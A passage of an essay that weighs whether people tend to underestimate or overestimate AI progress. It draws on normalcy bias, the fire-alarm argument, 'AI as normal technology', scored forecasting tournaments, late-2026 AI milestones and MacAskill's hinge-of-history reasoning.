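| The number of people | The birth of the greatest playwright | 7% |
| Technological and economic progress | The greatest invention so far | About 15% |

Alexander's last figure is a guess from economic data. World output roughly tripled during deBoer's life, from $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year. Alexander put this at about 20 percent of all economic growth, counting each doubling equally. A measure of productivity gave 15 percent. Since a change on the scale of farming or industry has happened twice, he doubled the 15 percent to get a prior probability of about 30 percent for another in one lifetime.

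The estimate that a tripling of the economy is 20 percent of all growth is probably too high. It would be right only if the economy had grown 243-fold in total, which is five triplings. Alexander has to start counting before farming, when a few million people produced very little, and the economy has grown tens of thousands of times over since then. That makes a tripling about a tenth of all growth and the prior about 20 percent. This is still ten times Karnofsky's one in fifty per century, although both men count the same two events, because Karnofsky divides them by ten thousand years and Alexander divides them by the amount of progress.

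Both sides accept that evidence can overturn a prior. In Alexander's example, a baby has a 0.05 percent chance of being born in Los Angeles but can be nearly certain of it after seeing the Hollywood sign through the window. The choice of prior still matters because it determines how much evidence is needed. Someone who starts at 0.033 percent needs evidence with a Bayes factor of about 3,000 to reach even odds, while someone who starts at 20 percent needs a factor of 4.

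DeBoer and Alexander were also answering different questions. DeBoer's calculation is about the single most important period in history, which is close to the hinge of history hypothesis, while Alexander's is about another change as large as the Industrial Revolution. DeBoer then applied his figure to living in "a particularly important period" at all, but that doesn't follow unless he says how many such periods there are. One of his readers thought every century was a turning point.

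Alexander's quick check on deBoer is weak too. He said that the closest humanity has come to destroying itself (a false Soviet warning of American missiles in 1983) and its biggest climate shock both happened in deBoer's lifetime. On a mailing list, the programmer Russell Standish objected that the eruption of Mount Toba about 70,000 years ago had nearly wiped humans out, and that ice sheets had since covered large parts of the planet. Alexander conceded in a footnote that an earlier warming was larger, though much slower.

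### No fire alarm

The best-known accusation in the other direction is older. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that the students who sat still while smoke filled the room were afraid of looking foolish. He thought a fire alarm gets people out mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He expected no such signal before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across nearly all kinds of thinking. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could reasonably conclude that chess was easier than they had supposed, and he expected that they could respond to every later milestone in the same way.

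This charge differs slightly from normalcy bias, because in Yudkowsky's account people may well suspect danger but mistake their embarrassment for uncertainty. His historical examples are closer to normalcy bias. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one. Yudkowsky argues that people who say "fifty years" usually mean "I don't see how to do it", and that an expert will feel this just as strongly two years before a breakthrough as fifty years before.

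If so, an expert's "fifty years" has a Bayes factor of about 1. It is no reason to think AGI is far off or, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, that it is near. He once asked a panel of eminent researchers, who had agreed that AGI was very distant, to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two tentatively answered. He concluded that their confidence did not come from any model of how the field would progress.

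Being surprised at the last minute doesn't prove bias, though. A LessWrong commenter on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* imagined rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The player should always expect to need 20 more rolls on average, even just before the 1 comes up. Wright may have been in that position. Fermi's 90 percent also allowed for being wrong one time in ten, and a list of famous mistakes leaves out the forecasts that were right. Experts don't always err on the side of caution, either. A MetaFilter commenter on the same essay complained that AI had been ten years away for longer than they had been alive.

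The researcher Katja Grace (2021) criticized the fire alarm metaphor, noting that people often ignore real fire alarms. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, a participant surrounded by calm actors stayed put even though an alarm was also ringing. Ten people died in a 1979 Woolworths fire, all of them in the restaurant, where some had wanted to finish their meals. Grace agreed that embarrassment makes people respond too slowly, but she thought that concern normally builds without an alarm, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk looking silly. She advised people to correct for the bias instead of assuming that everyone is paralysed.

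### February 2020

Nine years after Yudkowsky's essay, fear of looking foolish was not keeping people quiet. In *Something big is happening in AI*, published in February 2026, Matt Shumer (2026) asked readers to remember February 2020, when anybody stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd. He thought the world was in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID-19. He first posted the essay on X, which counted 75 million views.

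Shumer runs an AI company. As evidence, he said he could describe an app in plain English, leave the computer for four hours and come back to finished software that the AI had tested itself. He expected lawyers, accountants and doctors to have the same experience within one to five years. He blamed much of the public doubt on free versions of the tools, which he said were more than a year behind the paid ones.

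In *A.I.'s pandemic moment*, the journalist Max Read described the latest excitement about AI as one peak in a series. It had risen in 2023, collapsed, risen again in early 2025 and fallen that summer after a disappointing release from OpenAI, and he expected another low by early 2027. But he thought the swings were getting smaller, with fewer people predicting a sudden end to the world as we know it and fewer calling AI a scam. He considered deindustrialisation and the internet better comparisons than the pandemic, since each transformed society over decades without any one week when everybody noticed. In *Something big is happening in AI*, published in Fortune, Chilson and Frazier (2026) accepted that AI completes complex tasks at record speed but called Shumer's tone and conclusions irresponsible.

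The comparison with 2020 adds little to Shumer's testimony. He chose an outbreak that became a catastrophe rather than one that health workers stopped, such as SARS in 2003. People who worried early in 2020 also had daily case counts and a known route of transmission, so they could be proved right or wrong in weeks. Shumer's reports about his own work are real evidence about software. Whether the same thing will happen to law and medicine depends on how similar those jobs are to programming, and the pandemic is not evidence of that similarity.

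### Business as usual as an extraordinary forecast

Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* argues that continuity, which doubters usually treat as the safe assumption, is a very strange one. Like MacAskill, Karnofsky calculated that growth of 2 percent a year must be temporary. At that rate the economy would double every 35 years, and after 8,200 years each atom in the galaxy would have to support several economies as large as today's. Energy would run out sooner. If its use grew by 2.3 percent a year, people would need the output of every star in the galaxy within about 2,500 years.

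Some readers objected that people could keep making life better without using more materials. Karnofsky responded in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. He had already granted that technology might one day support whole economies on an atom, but said that this would take a greater transformation than any in history. Without that transformation, growth must fade away, collapse in a catastrophe, or speed up and hit the limits sooner. An economy that doubled every year could do so for at most 250 years.

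This calculation is weaker evidence about our own century than it seems. If growth at today's pace has to end within 82 centuries and is equally likely to end in any of them, the chance that it ends in this one is about 1 percent. The limit set by the number of atoms is therefore little reason to doubt someone who expects fifty more ordinary years.

Karnofsky's other evidence, that growth has sped up over history, bears more directly on the present. A chart that starts in 1950 shows a steady line, but on one that starts in 5000 BC, with the same figures for recent decades, the line is nearly vertical at the end. His colleague David Roodman fitted a curve to the long record, and it reached infinity this century. Karnofsky interprets this as the fastest growth possible before some limit intervenes. Economists dispute whether Roodman's curve is the right kind.

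DeBoer sees a slowdown over the last fifty years, and some of Karnofsky's own figures support this view. American growth averaged 2.5 percent a year from 2000 to 2020, 2.2 percent from 2010 and 2.05 percent from 2015, though all three periods end during the pandemic. So the two men disagree about whether to extend the trend of the past seventy years, which suggests similar growth ahead, or that of the past seven thousand, which suggests explosive growth.

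### AI as normal technology

The most developed case for continuity is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025 with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies and expect AI to have effects on that scale. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, not a new species or a superintelligence, and that its effects will take decades to unfold, as those of earlier technologies did.

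Their argument depends on the difference between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to use them well. Invention can be quick, but the other steps are slow because companies have to learn what goes wrong, retrain staff and reorganise their work, as factory owners did with electric motors. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. A program learned to beat everyone at chess within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because it is dangerous to let a car learn by trial and error on the road.

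Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust headline figures for AI adoption. One survey found that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, within two years of its release, whereas personal computers had taken three years to reach 20 percent. But AI accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, and trying it cost far less than buying a computer. They described their view as the median outcome and gave no probabilities.

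This is a status-quo expectation about speed, because it allows for enormous change but assumes that society will absorb AI about as slowly as it absorbed electricity. The journalist Derek Thompson explained why the speed might change by pointing out that cars, although they changed the world, could not improve themselves. If AI can do some of the work of building products and reorganising firms, past delays are a poor guide to how quickly society will absorb it.

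The essay is also compatible with transformative AI as Karnofsky defined it, by comparison with the Industrial Revolution, which also took decades. For that reason, *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* suggests that "normal" is the wrong word for a view that seems to allow machines to replace people in much of what they do.

### Updates and replies

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor tried to correct such readings in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They expected 2027 to look much like 2025, but not because they thought AI would stop improving, so people should not start agreeing with them because a new model disappoints, or stop because one impresses. As evidence of slow adoption, they noted that nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day.

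They also answered Alexander, who had criticised the original essay and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Alexander considers recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, central to the dispute. They had barely mentioned it because they think the obstacles lie outside the technology, where a better design can't remove them. In a footnote they admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved such self-improvement.

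By 2026 that condition was no longer confined to a footnote. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Adapting to the Transformation of Knowledge Work* (2026), the abstract of a May talk describes the automation of most cognitive labour as a possibility "worth taking seriously". In July, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a conference of machine-learning researchers that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, and explained why he was not very worried about recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of essays in *At a glance* includes a June essay on why AI won't replace software engineers and an August essay reporting that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

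In September the blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argued that the dispute comes down to whether AI will be able to do everything that people can do. If it will, workers couldn't move to tasks that machines can't yet perform, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to. That wouldn't undermine their argument about delay, since hospitals and courts might take decades to adopt even such a machine. Other critics think the debate shouldn't be about speed. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that the labour market may well be recognisable in 2035 but thinks AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. On the other side, Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, finds that people are adopting generative AI in an entirely ordinary way, which he calls boring.

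### What a charge of bias can prove

A charge of chronocentrism or normalcy bias is a reason to give less weight to a general feeling about AI, whether excited or calm, and to move back towards our prior, but not past it to the opposite conclusion. If a smoke detector goes off whenever somebody burns toast, its owner should pay less attention to the alarm, but can't conclude from it that there is no fire.

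Each side could also make its accusation whatever the truth about AI, because some people would exaggerate it even if it were going to fizzle out, and others would dismiss it even if it were about to transform everything. Shumer wrote that anyone who still thought progress had stalled either hadn't used current models, had a reason to play them down or was relying on memories of 2024. DeBoer could say that Shumer, who sells AI products, needs the present to be important. Both might be right about the other's motives, but that wouldn't show how much AI will change the world.

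Other people can check an argument in a way they can't check a feeling. Alexander found deBoer's misplaced decimal point without knowing anything about his psychology, and whether deBoer is right about slower growth since 1970 depends on the data, not on how much he wants to believe it.

Narayanan and Kapoor had attributed the common feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast to a cognitive bias, in which the change we are living through always seems bigger than the ones we have already adapted to. In their 2025 guide, they wrote that they had been wrong, because the feeling had a real cause and bias might be only a small part of the explanation. Home internet access came gradually, as prices fell and connections improved, so people had years to get used to it. By contrast, a new AI feature reaches everyone at once, and each person has to decide immediately whether to use it. But Narayanan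 and Kapoor kept their forecast because they still thought that instant release had probably made adoption only slightly faster.

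## Which way have forecasts about AI been wrong?

Old forecasts are a better test of which way people err about AI than accusations of bias, as long as the forecasts included dates and numbers and the questions were chosen before anyone knew the answers. The largest set that meets this standard comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists in one of these fields, and the rest were superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, mostly about world politics.

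### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, written by the tournament's organisers, scores the 38 of 172 questions that had been settled. Four of these were about how well AI would do on tests. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

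| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the superforecasters gave these results a 9.7 percent chance and the specialists gave them 24.6 percent. The specialists did better, but they too gave each result less than a 50 percent chance.

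The same people expected too much of green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the specialists' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million. If a general habit of expecting little change had caused the errors about AI, it should also have kept these forecasts close to the status quo.

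Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because the questions covered many quantities that change slowly and many unlikely events that didn't occur. The no-change rule must have done badly on the AI tests, where scores rose steeply. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

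The institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so we can't use the record so far to judge whose estimates for 2100 to trust.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters did better when they looked only one year ahead. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, compares a survey's median forecasts with the scores that models had reached by the end of 2025. The median was almost exactly right on two tests, fairly close on two others, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

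The Forecasting Research Institute then set up a standing panel to answer new questions every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). It has more than 330 computer scientists, economists and people from industry and policy organisations, plus about 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, joined in August 2025. He later scored some of the panel's forecasts together with his own in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

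One of the panel's questions used a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times how long skilled people need for various software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that this length was an hour and a half when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of just over three hours for a new Anthropic model.

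| Who made the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Survey median, in Epoch AI | 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Survey median, in Epoch AI | 60% on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, by the end of 2025 | 72.6% |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming-contest problems, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
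| Panel's experts, spring 2026 | METR tasks of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8 |
| Most forecasters, in Todd | AI assists 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters, in Todd | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |

In December 2026 Fortune reported that OpenAI's annual revenue was about $50 billion, well below the $70 billion widely quoted in September. But Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion in September, so their combined revenue still passed the superforecasters' figure early.

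The two FrontierMath forecasts suggest that not everyone expects too little. People who answered the survey around the start of 2025 were right about the end of that year. Todd forecast months later and was more optimistic than most of the panel, but he still gave a lower number than they did, for a date a year further off. People who volunteer for a survey about AI tests probably follow the tests closely, so the choice of whom to ask may matter as much as any shared bias.

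Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 10 to 12 percent as the continuation of a rise from 2 to 4, when the same growth rate would have taken the score from 10 to 20. He made this second mistake, an example of exponential growth bias, even though he thinks about growth curves for a living. He says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

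Todd chose which forecasts to score, and he has an interest in the answer because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He did include his own misses, and also a forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, which may turn out too high.

### The Millennium problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one.

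Most forecasters thought AI would take a long time to solve a Millennium Problem. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054, Todd reports. Todd gave a 7 percent chance by December 2027. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people gave a median of December 2035. Their question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), was stricter, because the AI had to work independently and a journal had to publish the proof. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts surveyed in August and September 2025 gave a 10 percent chance by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Their question also counted cases in which AI substantially helped.

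The experts' first two numbers are close to what the past rate of solutions would give. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 4 percent a year, which from September 2025 gives about a 9 percent chance of a solution by the end of 2027 and 19 percent by the end of 2030. The experts may not have reasoned this way, but the two forecasts amounted to assuming that mathematicians would keep solving these problems about as often as before, with AI helping each time. The past rate gives 46 percent by 2040, and only the experts' number for that year allowed for much acceleration.

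Optimists on the panel pointed to the olympiad gold medals and to a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium problems. Pessimists replied that these problems need new ideas, which they thought language models could not supply, whereas a gifted teenager can solve an olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques. Some gave low numbers because the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, so they thought the question could hardly resolve "yes" by 2027 whatever AI achieved. The 10 percent figure therefore somewhat understates what the panel thought AI could do.

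On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof by one of the company's internal models that a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether this was possible. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the company had set the model to work on all six open Millennium Prize problems a week earlier, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of them. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown.

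The institute later asked superforecasters how likely it was that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and they gave a 10 percent chance. On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on the proof and found every step valid. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

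### Forecasts that came too early

Older forecasts about AI more often overestimated how fast it would progress. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took almost forty. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Sixty-one years later, there is still a lot of work they can't do, especially physical work.

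In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. He allowed that it might take ten, and that deadline has passed too. Programs do read some kinds of scan very well. But Hinton inferred from his prediction about software that hospitals would not need new radiologists, and radiologists also decide which scans to order, discuss the results with other doctors and take responsibility for mistakes.

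Driverless cars came late in a similar way. In 2016 Ford announced that by 2021 it would mass-produce cars without steering wheels or pedals for ride-hailing services. It did not, and in 2022 it stopped funding the company developing the technology. Yet in 2020 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was carrying paying passengers around Phoenix without a driver. The forecasters were roughly right about when a car could first drive itself in a sunny, carefully mapped city, but they expected such cars to become common much too soon.

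AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades the most prominent public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one, an olympiad gold medal by 2025, had come true. The four misses were Hinton's prediction and three that chief executives made for 2025: Dario Amodei of Anthropic on AI writing 90 percent of code, Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human, and Sam Altman of OpenAI on AI agents joining the workforce. Altman's wording is vague enough that the verdict depends on the grader. Like the scoring of Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list, this grading can't identify forecasters who expected too little.

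Todd judges company leaders less harshly. He thinks that what they said would happen in six months mostly happened in six to eighteen. He also rates the *AI 2027* scenario as one of the most accurate forecasts, because events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as it described. The scenario underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The same team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) slightly shortens its forecasts for the next stages.

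### Capabilities and economic effects in late 2026

AI test scores are still rising at least as fast as their recent trend. Epoch AI combines many tests into its Capabilities Index, and the best score on it had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, the group reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the trend. Within days, Epoch found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same.

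AI also does a growing part of AI research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that it had built an "automated research intern", meeting a goal it had set a year earlier, and that it was aiming for a fully automated researcher by March 2028. By its own account, then, at least one bold company forecast came true on time. The figures in its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, suggest that such an intern would still need a lot of supervision. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

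Forecasting is itself an example. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably become as accurate as skilled humans on its own test. De Neufville now thinks they are close.

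The economic effects are much smaller. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the accompanying stock-market boom. At a growth rate of 2 percent a year, 0.3 percent is about two months' growth. Construction adds to GDP whether or not the finished building proves useful, so this estimate doesn't measure what AI itself contributes. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

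Companies report much the same. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of firms that had seen any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37 percent. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December. That share is rising only gradually, though it is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Narayanan and Kapoor said people should expect this gap between fast invention and slow use.

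Todd says that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. They slightly underestimated how much people would use AI at work and how much customers would pay for it, while Altman expected agents too soon. Forecasts of little technical change, however, have done badly.

But the weak economic figures are poor evidence about who will be right in the 2030s. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy after 2030 and someone who never expects it to would both have predicted an ordinary economy in 2026, so the figures barely favor either view (a Bayes factor of about 1). They are strong evidence only against forecasts that the transformation would already have happened.

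### Which groups erred, and why

Todd ranks superforecasters and the general public as having underestimated the pace of AI capabilities the most, with AI specialists doing somewhat better and company leaders expecting advances slightly too early. The 2022 results are consistent with this ranking of superforecasters and specialists.

Each group's error fits its habits. Company leaders attract customers and investors by promising major advances soon. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions about elections, wars and treaties, where it usually works to start from how often something has happened before and adjust cautiously. On the Millennium question, many of the panel's more pessimistic members stressed that only one problem had been solved in 25 years. That was sensible until the way people solve such problems changed. The AI researchers know the technology, but knowing how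 a system works doesn't give them practice at predicting when advances will come.

Researchers' answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers. The respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, which was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. Yet they gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every occupation only by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Because they are 69 years apart, someone could call the same researchers too early or too late depending on which answer they quoted.

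The panel's forecasts have a related weakness because some of its questions can't be settled by measurement. For these, the Forecasting Research Institute asks members to predict what the panel will later think. Its experts give an 80 percent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median date of 2050 if they do. A member who expects colleagues to be slow to accept that AGI exists should give a later date than their own estimate of when it will arrive. Readers discussing the institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the institute had misdescribed one such result, and it changed the wording.

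Forecasters have started to adjust. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters started well below the experts and moved about twice as far, whereas if they had simply been attached to the status quo, they would have been the last to change their minds.

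### How much a few related questions can prove

If the superforecasters of 2022 had been unbiased and the four AI tests independent, the chance of all four outcomes would have been 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000, which is too unlikely to blame on bad luck. But the tests were closely related, because the rapid improvement of language models raised all four scores. If an olympiad gold medal could come only when the other three scores had also been reached, the chance of all four would have been 2.3 percent, or 1 in 43. The true chance is somewhere between these figures, probably nearer the second. The settled questions covered about five subjects, so unbiased forecasters would have had roughly an 11 percent chance of at least one surprise that unlikely.

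Forecasts made one after another are better evidence. Forecasters who have just been surprised can correct for it, so if they are unbiased, their next error should be equally likely to fall in either direction. In spring 2026 the superforecasters already knew about the olympiad. Their median forecast for METR's measure at the end of the year was 3.5 hours, and one model came within half an hour of that in May. After the Navier–Stokes proof, they gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved, and one was solved within weeks. An outcome above the median should happen half the time and a 10 percent event one time in ten, so an unbiased forecaster would see both about one time in 20.

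That is a reason to suspect a real lag, but the panel answers many questions every month, and writers pick out the ones with striking answers. A fair count would include all the panel's settled questions. The 2022 tournament came closest to this, and its forecasts about AI and green technology were wrong in opposite directions.

The misses are also concentrated in mathematics (MATH, the olympiad, FrontierMath and the Millennium problems) and software (LiveCodeBench Pro, Cybench and METR's tasks). In both fields a computer can check answers, which makes it easy to train a model by trial and error. Williams suggests that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis might not carry over to planning a wedding. A forecaster who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics might therefore be right about nursing or law, but nobody has scored enough forecasts about either to know.

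A broader comparison suggests that group forecasts have no strong general bias. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions on four forecasting platforms. Events happened about as often as forecasters predicted, although in some highly consequential areas their probabilities were consistently too high or too low. Forecasters may therefore err consistently about AI without underrating change in general.

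Some of the panel's other forecasts will test this outside mathematics and code. The experts expect AI-discovered drugs to make up 1.6 percent of sales of recently approved American medicines in 2027, and AI to use 4 percent of the country's electricity that year. Drug trials take years and power stations take time to build, so even rapid improvement in AI models can't change either figure quickly. If these forecasts also prove too low, it will be much harder to attribute the superforecasters' record to one surprising technology in two unusual fields.

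## Do the two tendencies cancel out?

The forecasters of 2022 expected too little of AI and too much of green technology. Opposite errors like these could balance, leaving most people's sense of their own era about right, but whether they do depends on the kind of errors people make. The most careful argument on the subject concerns the hinge of history hypothesis, and it starts from only one of the two errors.

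### Why a sense of living at the hinge is suspect

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) argued that anyone who seems to be living at the hinge of history has probably made a mistake. He compared the claim to a card trick. Any particular order of a shuffled pack has a chance of about 1 in 10<sup>68</sup>, yet when a dealer lays out a random-looking sequence, we believe what we see. If the dealer lays out every suit in order from two to ace, we conclude that nobody shuffled the pack. A shuffled pack is as likely to produce that order as any other, but an unshuffled pack is a far better explanation.

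MacAskill calls the feeling of living at the most influential time ever "fishy" because, before considering the evidence, it is extremely unlikely to be correct, while bad reasoning is common.

He gave three reasons to expect bad reasoning. We easily see the importance of what is happening around us, but we can't picture future technologies and institutions, and we take past upheavals for granted. He also suspected himself of confirmation bias. He wanted the world to do much more to prevent human extinction, and people are more likely to act if they think the risk is high, so he had a motive to overstate it. Finally, he thought people had a poor record of judging new technology and had exaggerated the dangers of, for example, nuclear power, genetically modified crops, bicycles, trains and many modern drugs.

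The track record is the weakest of the three. MacAskill called his examples anecdotes and said he would love to see a thorough study of how often people overreact and underreact to new technology. His examples are also about danger rather than importance. Trains are on his list because people feared them too much, but Ridley used steam locomotives as an example of a technology whose long-run effects people underestimated. Confirmation bias can work in either direction, since someone who dislikes the idea of new regulation has a motive to believe that nothing unusual is going on.

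MacAskill then estimated a prior of 1 in 100,000 that ours is the most influential century. He gave civilisation a 0.01 percent chance of lasting a trillion years, or ten billion centuries, so the expected number of centuries to come is at least a million. He compared the present with only the first tenth of these, or 100,000 centuries, because the last centuries will have little future left to influence.

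He based the Bayes factor on the assumption that people at the real hinge would certainly see signs of it, and that people in one of every hundred ordinary centuries would see equally convincing signs. The evidence is then 100 times as likely at the hinge as in an ordinary century. Out of 100,000 centuries, the one true hinge and about 1,000 ordinary centuries would look like the hinge, so the chance that ours is the real one is about 1 in 1,000.

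He thought one century in a hundred was a cautious guess. The founding of the great religions, the Reformation, the colonial period, the start of the Industrial Revolution and the two world wars might all have seemed decisive to people living through them. If ten of the last hundred centuries looked like the hinge, the Bayes factor is 10 and the probability falls to about 1 in 10,000.

But that rate depends on whose impression counts. Somebody has probably expected the end of the world in nearly every century, so the existence of such people has a Bayes factor of about 1. It could be much rarer in ordinary times for most informed people to share the belief. William Miller's followers, for example, were about 0.3 percent of Americans. One reader of MacAskill's post suspected that for most of history people thought they lived in a stagnant or cyclical world that nobody could change, and were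 right. Another replied that religious movements expecting a transformed world had been fairly common, but that the idea of steady progress was new and had arrived with real progress. If so, a widespread sense of being at a turning point is better evidence of actually being at one than MacAskill allowed, though neither reader gave figures.

### People who wrongly thought their time was ordinary

In another comment on the post, the pseudonymous writer gwern pointed out that some people had wrongly judged their own time to be ordinary, and gave Lucretius and Newton as examples. Their texts only partly support this, but English people in the 1790s would also be an example. Gwern added that if progress is accelerating, or even just steady, every era can have more influence on the future than all the eras before it. In that case, people who call their own time ordinary would always be wrong.

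MacAskill replied that such misses gave him no reason to think the hinge hypothesis is likely. He added that if each generation is more influential than the last, altruists should save their money for future generations.

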